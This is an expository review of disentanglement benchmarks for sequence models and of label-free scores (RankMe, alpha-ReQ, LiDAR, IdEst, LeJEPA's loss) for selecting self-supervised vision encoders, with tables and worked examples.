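Research on sequences often assumes that some factors, such as a person's identity, stay constant throughout a recording while others, such as facial expression, change. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) tests how well six methods separate several factors of each kind. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for three of the methods. The VAE is a basic version for sequences. MGP-VAE uses priors that describe how each factor varies over time. SSM-SKD, the paper's own method, makes the code evolve linearly over time and reserves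 one component for everything that stays constant.

| Data | VAE | MGP-VAE | SSM-SKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animated characters (Sprites) | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 3D Shapes videos | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| dSprites videos, static version | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| dSprites videos, dynamic version | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Melodies | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Air quality in Beijing | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

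SSM-SKD came first or tied for first on all six data sets, but the basic VAE nearly matched it on 3D Shapes and tied with it on air quality, the only data set of real measurements. MGP-VAE, which makes more elaborate assumptions about time, did worse than the basic VAE on four of the six.

All the methods had trouble with real video. Barami and colleagues used SSM-SKD to swap the part of the code that represents a person's sex between two clips of people talking. The results were blurry, and the background changed too. The researchers report similar limitations in the other methods and suspect that the cause is the autoencoder designs most of them share.

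Evaluating these models still requires knowing the factors. Barami and colleagues use labels to find which coordinates encode which factor. For videos without labels, they have a vision-language model propose a list of factors and label the clips. On 100 clips of talking people, the model agreed with human annotators about sex every time, about hair colour 84% of the time and about shirt colour 63%. On two artificial data sets, ranking the methods by the model's labels gave almost the same order as ranking them by the true labels. This saves annotation work, but the model's labels are also a form of supervision, because it learned what to call a factor from text and pictures made by people.

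## Label-free scores for self-supervised encoders

After deciding what an encoder should ignore, a researcher still has to choose which encoder to keep. Training SimCLR on unlabelled photographs involves choosing a learning rate, the settings of the loss and when to stop, while someone who downloads a trained encoder can choose from hundreds. The usual goal is accuracy on later tasks, not disentanglement, and researchers normally measure it with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its codes and test the classifier on new pictures. A linear classifier can undo any rotation of the code, so finding the right axes matters much less than it does for disentanglement. The probe's accuracy depends on which information the code contains and how easily a linear classifier can use it, and measuring that takes labels.

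The training loss is often a poor substitute for labels in judging an encoder. If a loss only compared two views of the same picture, an encoder could minimize it by giving every picture the same code. Researchers call this failure collapse, and each method has its own loss and its own way to prevent it. In DINO, for example, a network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, so the target moves throughout training and a lower loss need not mean a better encoder. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, point out that researchers had tuned all the existing methods with labels. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, add that long training can badly damage a representation, even with settings that have worked before.

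### Four scores

Several label-free scores are meant to predict a probe's accuracy from how the codes are distributed. Unlike agreement between runs, they need only one trained model.

RankMe estimates how many directions the cloud fills. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the table of codes measure how far the cloud extends from the origin in perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pₖ, and

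RankMe = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

If four singular values are equal, each share is 0.25, the sum in the exponent is log 4, and RankMe is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the exponent is about 0.168 and RankMe is about 1.18, because nearly all the codes lie along one line. Garrido and colleagues prefer high values because a linear classifier can separate classes more easily when it has more directions to use. They compute the score on the output of the projector, a small network that most of these methods attach to the encoder during training and discard afterwards.

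α-ReQ, from Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ*, describes how quickly the spread falls off. It lists the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components, from largest to smallest, and fits the curve

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

At α = 1 the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first, and at α = 2 it has a hundredth. Values near 1 are supposed to be best. The fitted α can depend heavily on which components the fit includes.

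Thilak and colleagues object that a linear map can change these variances arbitrarily. Suppose a code has four uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and equal spread, so that RankMe is 4. Multiplying one coordinate by 97 changes the shares to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 and lowers RankMe to 1.18. An unregularised linear classifier would be exactly as accurate as before.

LiDAR, their alternative, compares the variation between pictures with the variation between altered views of one picture. Let Σ_b be the covariance of the pictures' average codes, and Σ_w the average covariance of the views around their own picture's average, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR takes the eigenvalues of

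Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

and puts them into the RankMe formula in place of the singular values. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 between pictures and 0.01 between views, while two others have 0.01 between pictures and 1 between views. The total variance is 1.01 in every coordinate, so RankMe, computed on one view of each picture, is 4. The eigenvalues are 100, 100, 0.01 and 0.01, so LiDAR is about 2. It has effectively ignored the two coordinates that mostly record the alteration.

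RankMe, α-ReQ and intrinsic dimension use only the codes, whereas LiDAR also uses the augmentations and so depends on someone's judgement about which changes to an input should leave its code unchanged.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within the cloud. A helix takes up three dimensions, but one number, the distance along the curve, locates any point on it. A common estimator, TwoNN, divides each code's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the cloud has d dimensions and roughly constant density nearby, this ratio μ exceeds m with probability m^(−d), which leads to the estimate

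d = N / Σᵢ log μᵢ

for N codes. On a curve, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is typically only 7% further. Low values are supposed to be better.

*IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) shows that TwoNN can fail badly. When points are spaced evenly along a helix, each point's two nearest neighbours are about equally far away. The ratio μ of those distances is then close to 1, so log μ is close to zero and the estimate goes to infinity. The paper's score, IdEst, connects the codes with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that joins all the points. For n points in d dimensions, the tree's length grows like n^((d−1)/d). IdEst measures the length for samples of increasing size, finds the slope m of length against sample size on a log-log plot, and computes d = 1/(1 − m). If four times as many points make the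 tree twice as long, then m = 0.5 and d = 2.

### How high rank and low dimension can go together

RankMe gives higher scores to encoders whose embeddings spread across many directions, while the intrinsic-dimension criterion favours embeddings with few degrees of freedom. These criteria conflict when the embeddings lie on a flat surface, but embeddings on a curved surface can satisfy both because the surface can extend in many directions while having few degrees of freedom.

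Suppose the pictures differ in a single cyclic property t, such as the direction an object faces. One encoder outputs (cos t, sin t). Another outputs cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on to cos 10t, sin 10t. If all directions are equally common, the 20 coordinates of the second code are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so its RankMe is 20, compared with 2 for the first. Both codes trace a closed curve, so each has intrinsic dimension 1. A linear classifier can separate only one continuous range of directions from the rest using the first code, but up to ten separate ranges using the second.

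High rank gives a linear classifier more ways to divide up the pictures. Low intrinsic dimension means that the codes differ in few independent ways, so a limited number of labelled examples can cover them densely. When Mordacq and colleagues trained DINO, RankMe's estimate of rank rose, intrinsic dimension fell and accuracy improved.

But neither RankMe nor the dimension depends on what t is. If t were the hue of the background, both would be the same for the second code, even though the code would be useless for naming the object.

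### Choosing hyperparameters within one method

Garrido and colleagues tested RankMe on 110 encoders from five methods, all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each method they varied the learning rate, the weight decay and the settings of the loss. Within a method, encoders with higher RankMe generally had higher probe accuracy, both on ImageNet and on other data sets. Choosing settings by RankMe recovered most of the accuracy achieved by choosing them with ImageNet labels. A high rank was necessary for high accuracy but not sufficient, since the best encoder for recognising car models did not have the highest rank. They advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method, because other factors also affect accuracy.

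I-JEPA, which predicts the codes of hidden blocks of a picture from the visible part, was a harder test. Its rank rises early in training and then falls, and its accuracy peaks far from the highest rank. Thilak and colleagues varied one I-JEPA hyperparameter at a time and used Kendall's τ to compare each score's ranking of the encoders with their ranking by probe accuracy. τ is 1 if the two rankings put every pair of encoders in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. RankMe had a τ of 0.58, which means it agreed with probe accuracy on about 79% of pairs, and LiDAR had 0.82, or about 91%. The encoder with the highest RankMe score had an accuracy of 56.8%, the one with the highest LiDAR score had 67.9%, and the most accurate encoder had 70.6%.

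Much of LiDAR's advantage may come from using the altered pictures. When Thilak and colleagues computed RankMe on altered pictures, its τ rose to 0.75 and it chose the same encoder as LiDAR. When they varied all the hyperparameters at random, this version of RankMe had the highest τ, at 0.90, compared with 0.84 for LiDAR and 0.83 for the original RankMe.

Mordacq and colleagues motivate IdEst with a theorem that Konz and Mazurowski published in 2024. It bounds the error of a classifier on new data by a quantity of order

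K × N^(−1/d)

where N is the number of examples, d is the intrinsic dimension of the codes, and K limits how fast the loss can change. For d = 5, halving this quantity takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many examples. For d = 10 it takes 1,024 times as many.

The bound applies only to classifiers that fit all their training labels. A collapsed encoder has dimension zero, but no classifier can fit the labels from its codes, so the encoder with the lowest dimension is not always the best. Mordacq and colleagues also acknowledge that two encoders with the same dimension can differ in accuracy, because the theorem limits only how slowly the error falls.

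They trained encoders with three methods, including VICReg, which penalises coordinates that are correlated or vary too little. They used each score to select one encoder from each pool. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of the selected encoders in per cent.

| Pool | Worst to best | α-ReQ | RankMe | LiDAR | IdEst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg (ResNet-50) | 37.5 to 69.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
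| DINO (ViT-S) | 48.4 to 69.1 | 58.6 | 63.6 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| DINO (ResNet-50) | 57.9 to 68.4 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| I-JEPA (ViT-B) | 49.0 to 66.5 | 49.0 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

On average, IdEst's choices fell 2.0 points short of the best encoder, RankMe's 2.8, LiDAR's 3.0 and α-ReQ's about 12. Four small pools are not enough to rank the first three. IdEst also had clear failures. When only VICReg's learning rate varied, it chose an encoder with 62.3%, almost the worst in a range from 62.2% to 66.5%. Still, IdEst, RankMe and LiDAR all avoided the very bad settings, which is useful to someone with no labels. The pools varied hyperparameters, so they do not show whether a score can choose between random seeds.

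Selecting an encoder by its accuracy on one labelled data set can give worse results on other data sets than selecting it without labels. The VICReg encoder with the best ImageNet accuracy averaged 62.9% on five other data sets, whereas those selected using LiDAR and IdEst averaged 66.6% and 65.0%, respectively.

The shape of the codes also cannot show whether an augmentation suits the task. Jia, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Estimation of Target Task Performance from Unsupervised Pretext Task*, estimate this before the full training run, but they use labels. From five labelled and 50 unlabelled images per class, they estimate how well a model can learn the assumption behind the training task, how often that assumption is true, and how much satisfying it helps with the target task. Across more than a hundred training tasks, their estimates correlated strongly with accuracy after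 full training.

### Choosing among public models

Public encoders differ in architecture, size, training data and training method, so a score that works within one method may fail across them. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, compared the scores on 260 vision models, of which 209 had learned from labels, 32 were self-supervised and 19 combined the two. Arputharaj and colleagues computed every score on the encoder's own output because public releases usually leave out the projector. They measured accuracy with a linear classifier fitted by regularised least squares, which has an exact solution and needs no training runs. The table gives the rank correlations with accuracy on the six main data sets. Intrinsic dimension is expected to correlate negatively with accuracy.

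| Data set | RankMe | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.24 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.22 | −0.63 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 0.38 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 (flower species) | 0.09 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | −0.21 |

Arputharaj and colleagues call intrinsic dimension the most reliable of the scores, because its correlation with accuracy was statistically significant and had the expected sign on all six data sets. RankMe's correlation was much weaker on three of them, about equal on Food-101, and stronger on scenes and satellite images. α-ReQ's correlations were near zero on most data sets. If dimension and accuracy were normally distributed, picking the model with the lower dimension would select the better of two random models about 78% of the time at a correlation of −0.76, and about 56% of the time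 at −0.18. The ImageNet figures are weaker evidence, because most of the models had used ImageNet in training.

The overall figures don't show the large differences between groups. The next table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the six data sets for each group. ConvNeXt, RegNet and ResNet are families of convolutional networks, and ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Group | Models | RankMe | Intrinsic dimension |
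|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 52 | 0.36 to 0.82 | −0.95 to −0.05 |
| RegNet | 63 | 0.70 to 0.94 | −0.64 to −0.25 |
| ResNet | 64 | 0.55 to 0.84 | −0.62 to 0.28 |
| ViT | 55 | 0.18 to 0.65 | −0.91 to −0.06 |
| Supervised | 209 | 0.18 to 0.52 | −0.66 to −0.11 |
| Self-supervised | 32 | −0.18 to 0.62 | −0.88 to 0.28 |

RankMe correlated with accuracy within an architecture in 23 of 24 cases, and far more strongly than across the whole collection. One reason is that RankMe cannot exceed the length of the code. In Mordacq and colleagues' list of public models, VICReg's ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers and reaches 73.0% on ImageNet, while the smallest DINOv2 model outputs 384 and reaches 80.4%. Comparing their RankMe values would mostly compare their code lengths.

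Code length may also explain much of RankMe's success within an architecture, because larger versions of a network tend to have longer codes and higher accuracy. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by code length, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive, and several were strongly negative. Choosing the largest model in each family might have worked about as well as using RankMe. Intrinsic dimension was more reliable in a similar check. After the researchers controlled for the number of parameters, its correlation in the whole collection remained significant on every data set except Places-365.

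For self-supervised models, intrinsic dimension was a good guide on five data sets, with correlations from −0.46 to −0.88, but the correlation had the wrong sign on EuroSAT. Another score in the comparison, Self-Cluster, measures how far the codes, scaled to length 1, are from being spread evenly over a sphere. It did better on the same five data sets, with correlations from −0.63 to −0.91, but was useless for supervised models. The figures for self-supervised models are much less certain than those for the whole collection, because there are only 32 such models and many of them are related.

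Mordacq and colleagues computed IdEst for 33 public models from 14 methods. On ImageNet, its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.74, compared with 0.49 for RankMe. Dimensions computed on ImageNet pictures also predicted accuracy on other data sets. Models trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP, fitted the trend worst. IdEst took 13 minutes for the largest DINOv2 model, while training a linear probe took more than five hours.

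Intrinsic dimension can therefore help shorten a list of public encoders for object recognition. For scenes or satellite images, it is only slightly better than guessing, and it is not accurate enough on any data set to choose between two good models.

### LeJEPA's loss as a selection rule

If the training loss itself followed accuracy, nobody would need a separate score. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, report that theirs does. LeJEPA minimises

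loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

The prediction loss is small when different views of a picture have similar codes. By default, LeJEPA takes two large crops and six small ones, averages the codes of the large crops, and computes the mean squared distance from this average to the codes of all eight crops.

SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization) prevents collapse by pushing the codes towards a standard normal distribution. It projects them onto about a thousand new random directions at each step and tests whether the projected values x look normal along each one. The test compares the average of e^(itx) with e^(−t²/2), its value for a standard normal distribution, over a range of t. If every code were zero, the average would be 1 for every t, whereas the normal value is 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.14 at t = 2. A collapsed encoder would thus have a large SIGReg even though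 its prediction loss would be perfect. Balestriero and LeCun chose the normal distribution because they proved that, under certain conditions, it minimises the worst-case error of later classifiers for a given total variance.

Both terms have fixed targets, which makes the loss easier to compare between runs than DINO's. Balestriero and LeCun trained models with different learning rates, weight decays, training lengths and values of λ. The rank correlation between training loss and probe accuracy was about 85%, with lower losses going with higher accuracy. Runs with different λ weight the two terms differently, so they also tried dividing the loss by a power of λ:

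rescaled loss = loss / λ^α

This α is unrelated to the one in α-ReQ. At α ≈ 0.4, the correlation rose to nearly 99%.

Balestriero and LeCun used labels to choose that exponent. They computed the correlation for a range of exponents, which requires the models' test accuracy, and reported the exponent that gave the highest correlation. The 85% figure did not require choosing an exponent. The exponent is a single number and worked for several data sets and models, so it may well carry over to new ones, but the 99% figure measures how well the rule fits the models used to find it. A fair test would fix the exponent at 0.4 in advance and apply it to new data. The 99% figure does not appear to have been independently replicated. Someone who keeps λ the same in every run does not need the exponent, because dividing all the losses by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

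*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) trains similar encoders on data with known factors. It also found that the two losses together identified the encoders that recovered those factors, while neither did alone. With a regularisation weight of 0.001, the views' codes agreed almost as well as possible but had the wrong distribution. With a weight of 0.5, the distribution was right but the agreement was much worse. The main experiments still used the true factors to choose the weight.

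A closer match to the normal distribution is not always better, either. LeJEPA applies SIGReg after the projector, and *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a second SIGReg term at the encoder's output. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the encoder's codes became closer to normally distributed by several measures, but linear-probe accuracy fell by 1.4 points and nearest-neighbour accuracy by 4.3.

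LeJEPA's result supports using the loss to choose hyperparameters for LeJEPA, but not to choose between a LeJEPA model and a public DINO or CLIP model, which was trained with a different loss.

### Choosing when to stop

A researcher also has to decide which checkpoint of a training run to keep. Mordacq and colleagues found that IdEst fell as accuracy rose during the training of VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA, except in the first few epochs. This is weak evidence that IdEst can identify the best checkpoint, because any quantity that falls steadily during training would show the same pattern. A better test would use a run in which the encoder gets worse during training.

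Kakati (2026), *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, found such runs with a simplified version of LeJEPA. The training images were simulated and had three known factors, two for shape and one for energy, which mainly sets the brightness. At each checkpoint, Kakati fitted linear regressions from the codes to the factors and averaged the share of variance explained. In nine of ten runs with different seeds, this average rose, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak, while the training loss kept falling and RankMe kept rising.

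Kakati tracked eleven label-free signals, including the loss, RankMe, α-ReQ, LiDAR and intrinsic dimension, but not IdEst. After the drop, the damaged encoders scored better on eight of the signals than encoders from runs without a drop. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe always gave one at or after the start of the decline. The median reduction in variance explained was 0.21, the same as from keeping the last checkpoint. Selecting by intrinsic dimension also mostly gave late checkpoints. Selecting by α-ReQ gave early ones, which did little harm in these runs but reduced accuracy in runs that kept improving. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes gave timely warning of at most 9 of 26 declines.

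The way Kakati made the pairs helps explain why the loss did not reveal the decline. The two views in each pair had identical values for all three factors and differed only in random grain. Any code that depends only on the factors then has a prediction loss of zero, whether or not it keeps all three in a readable form. SIGReg checks only the distribution of the codes. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) treats LeJEPA as a search for the normally distributed code whose values correlate most between the two views. When the views have identical factors, many different codes reach the same maximum correlation. The decline disappeared when Kakati partly redrew the shape factors between the views, although this does not explain why training moved away from a good code.

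These were small encoders trained on one kind of simulated picture, so the decline may be rare in ordinary use. It occurred in three of ten runs with the SIGReg weight that Balestriero and LeCun recommend. The decline does not contradict their 85% figure, which compares runs with different settings rather than points within a single run.

Kakati first computed LiDAR on groups of pictures that shared their energy but not their shape, and this version happened to flag most of the declines by rising sharply when the energy became harder to read. Since a higher LiDAR is supposed to be better, selecting encoders by this score would still have favoured the damaged ones. Building such groups also requires knowing which factors are shape and which is energy.
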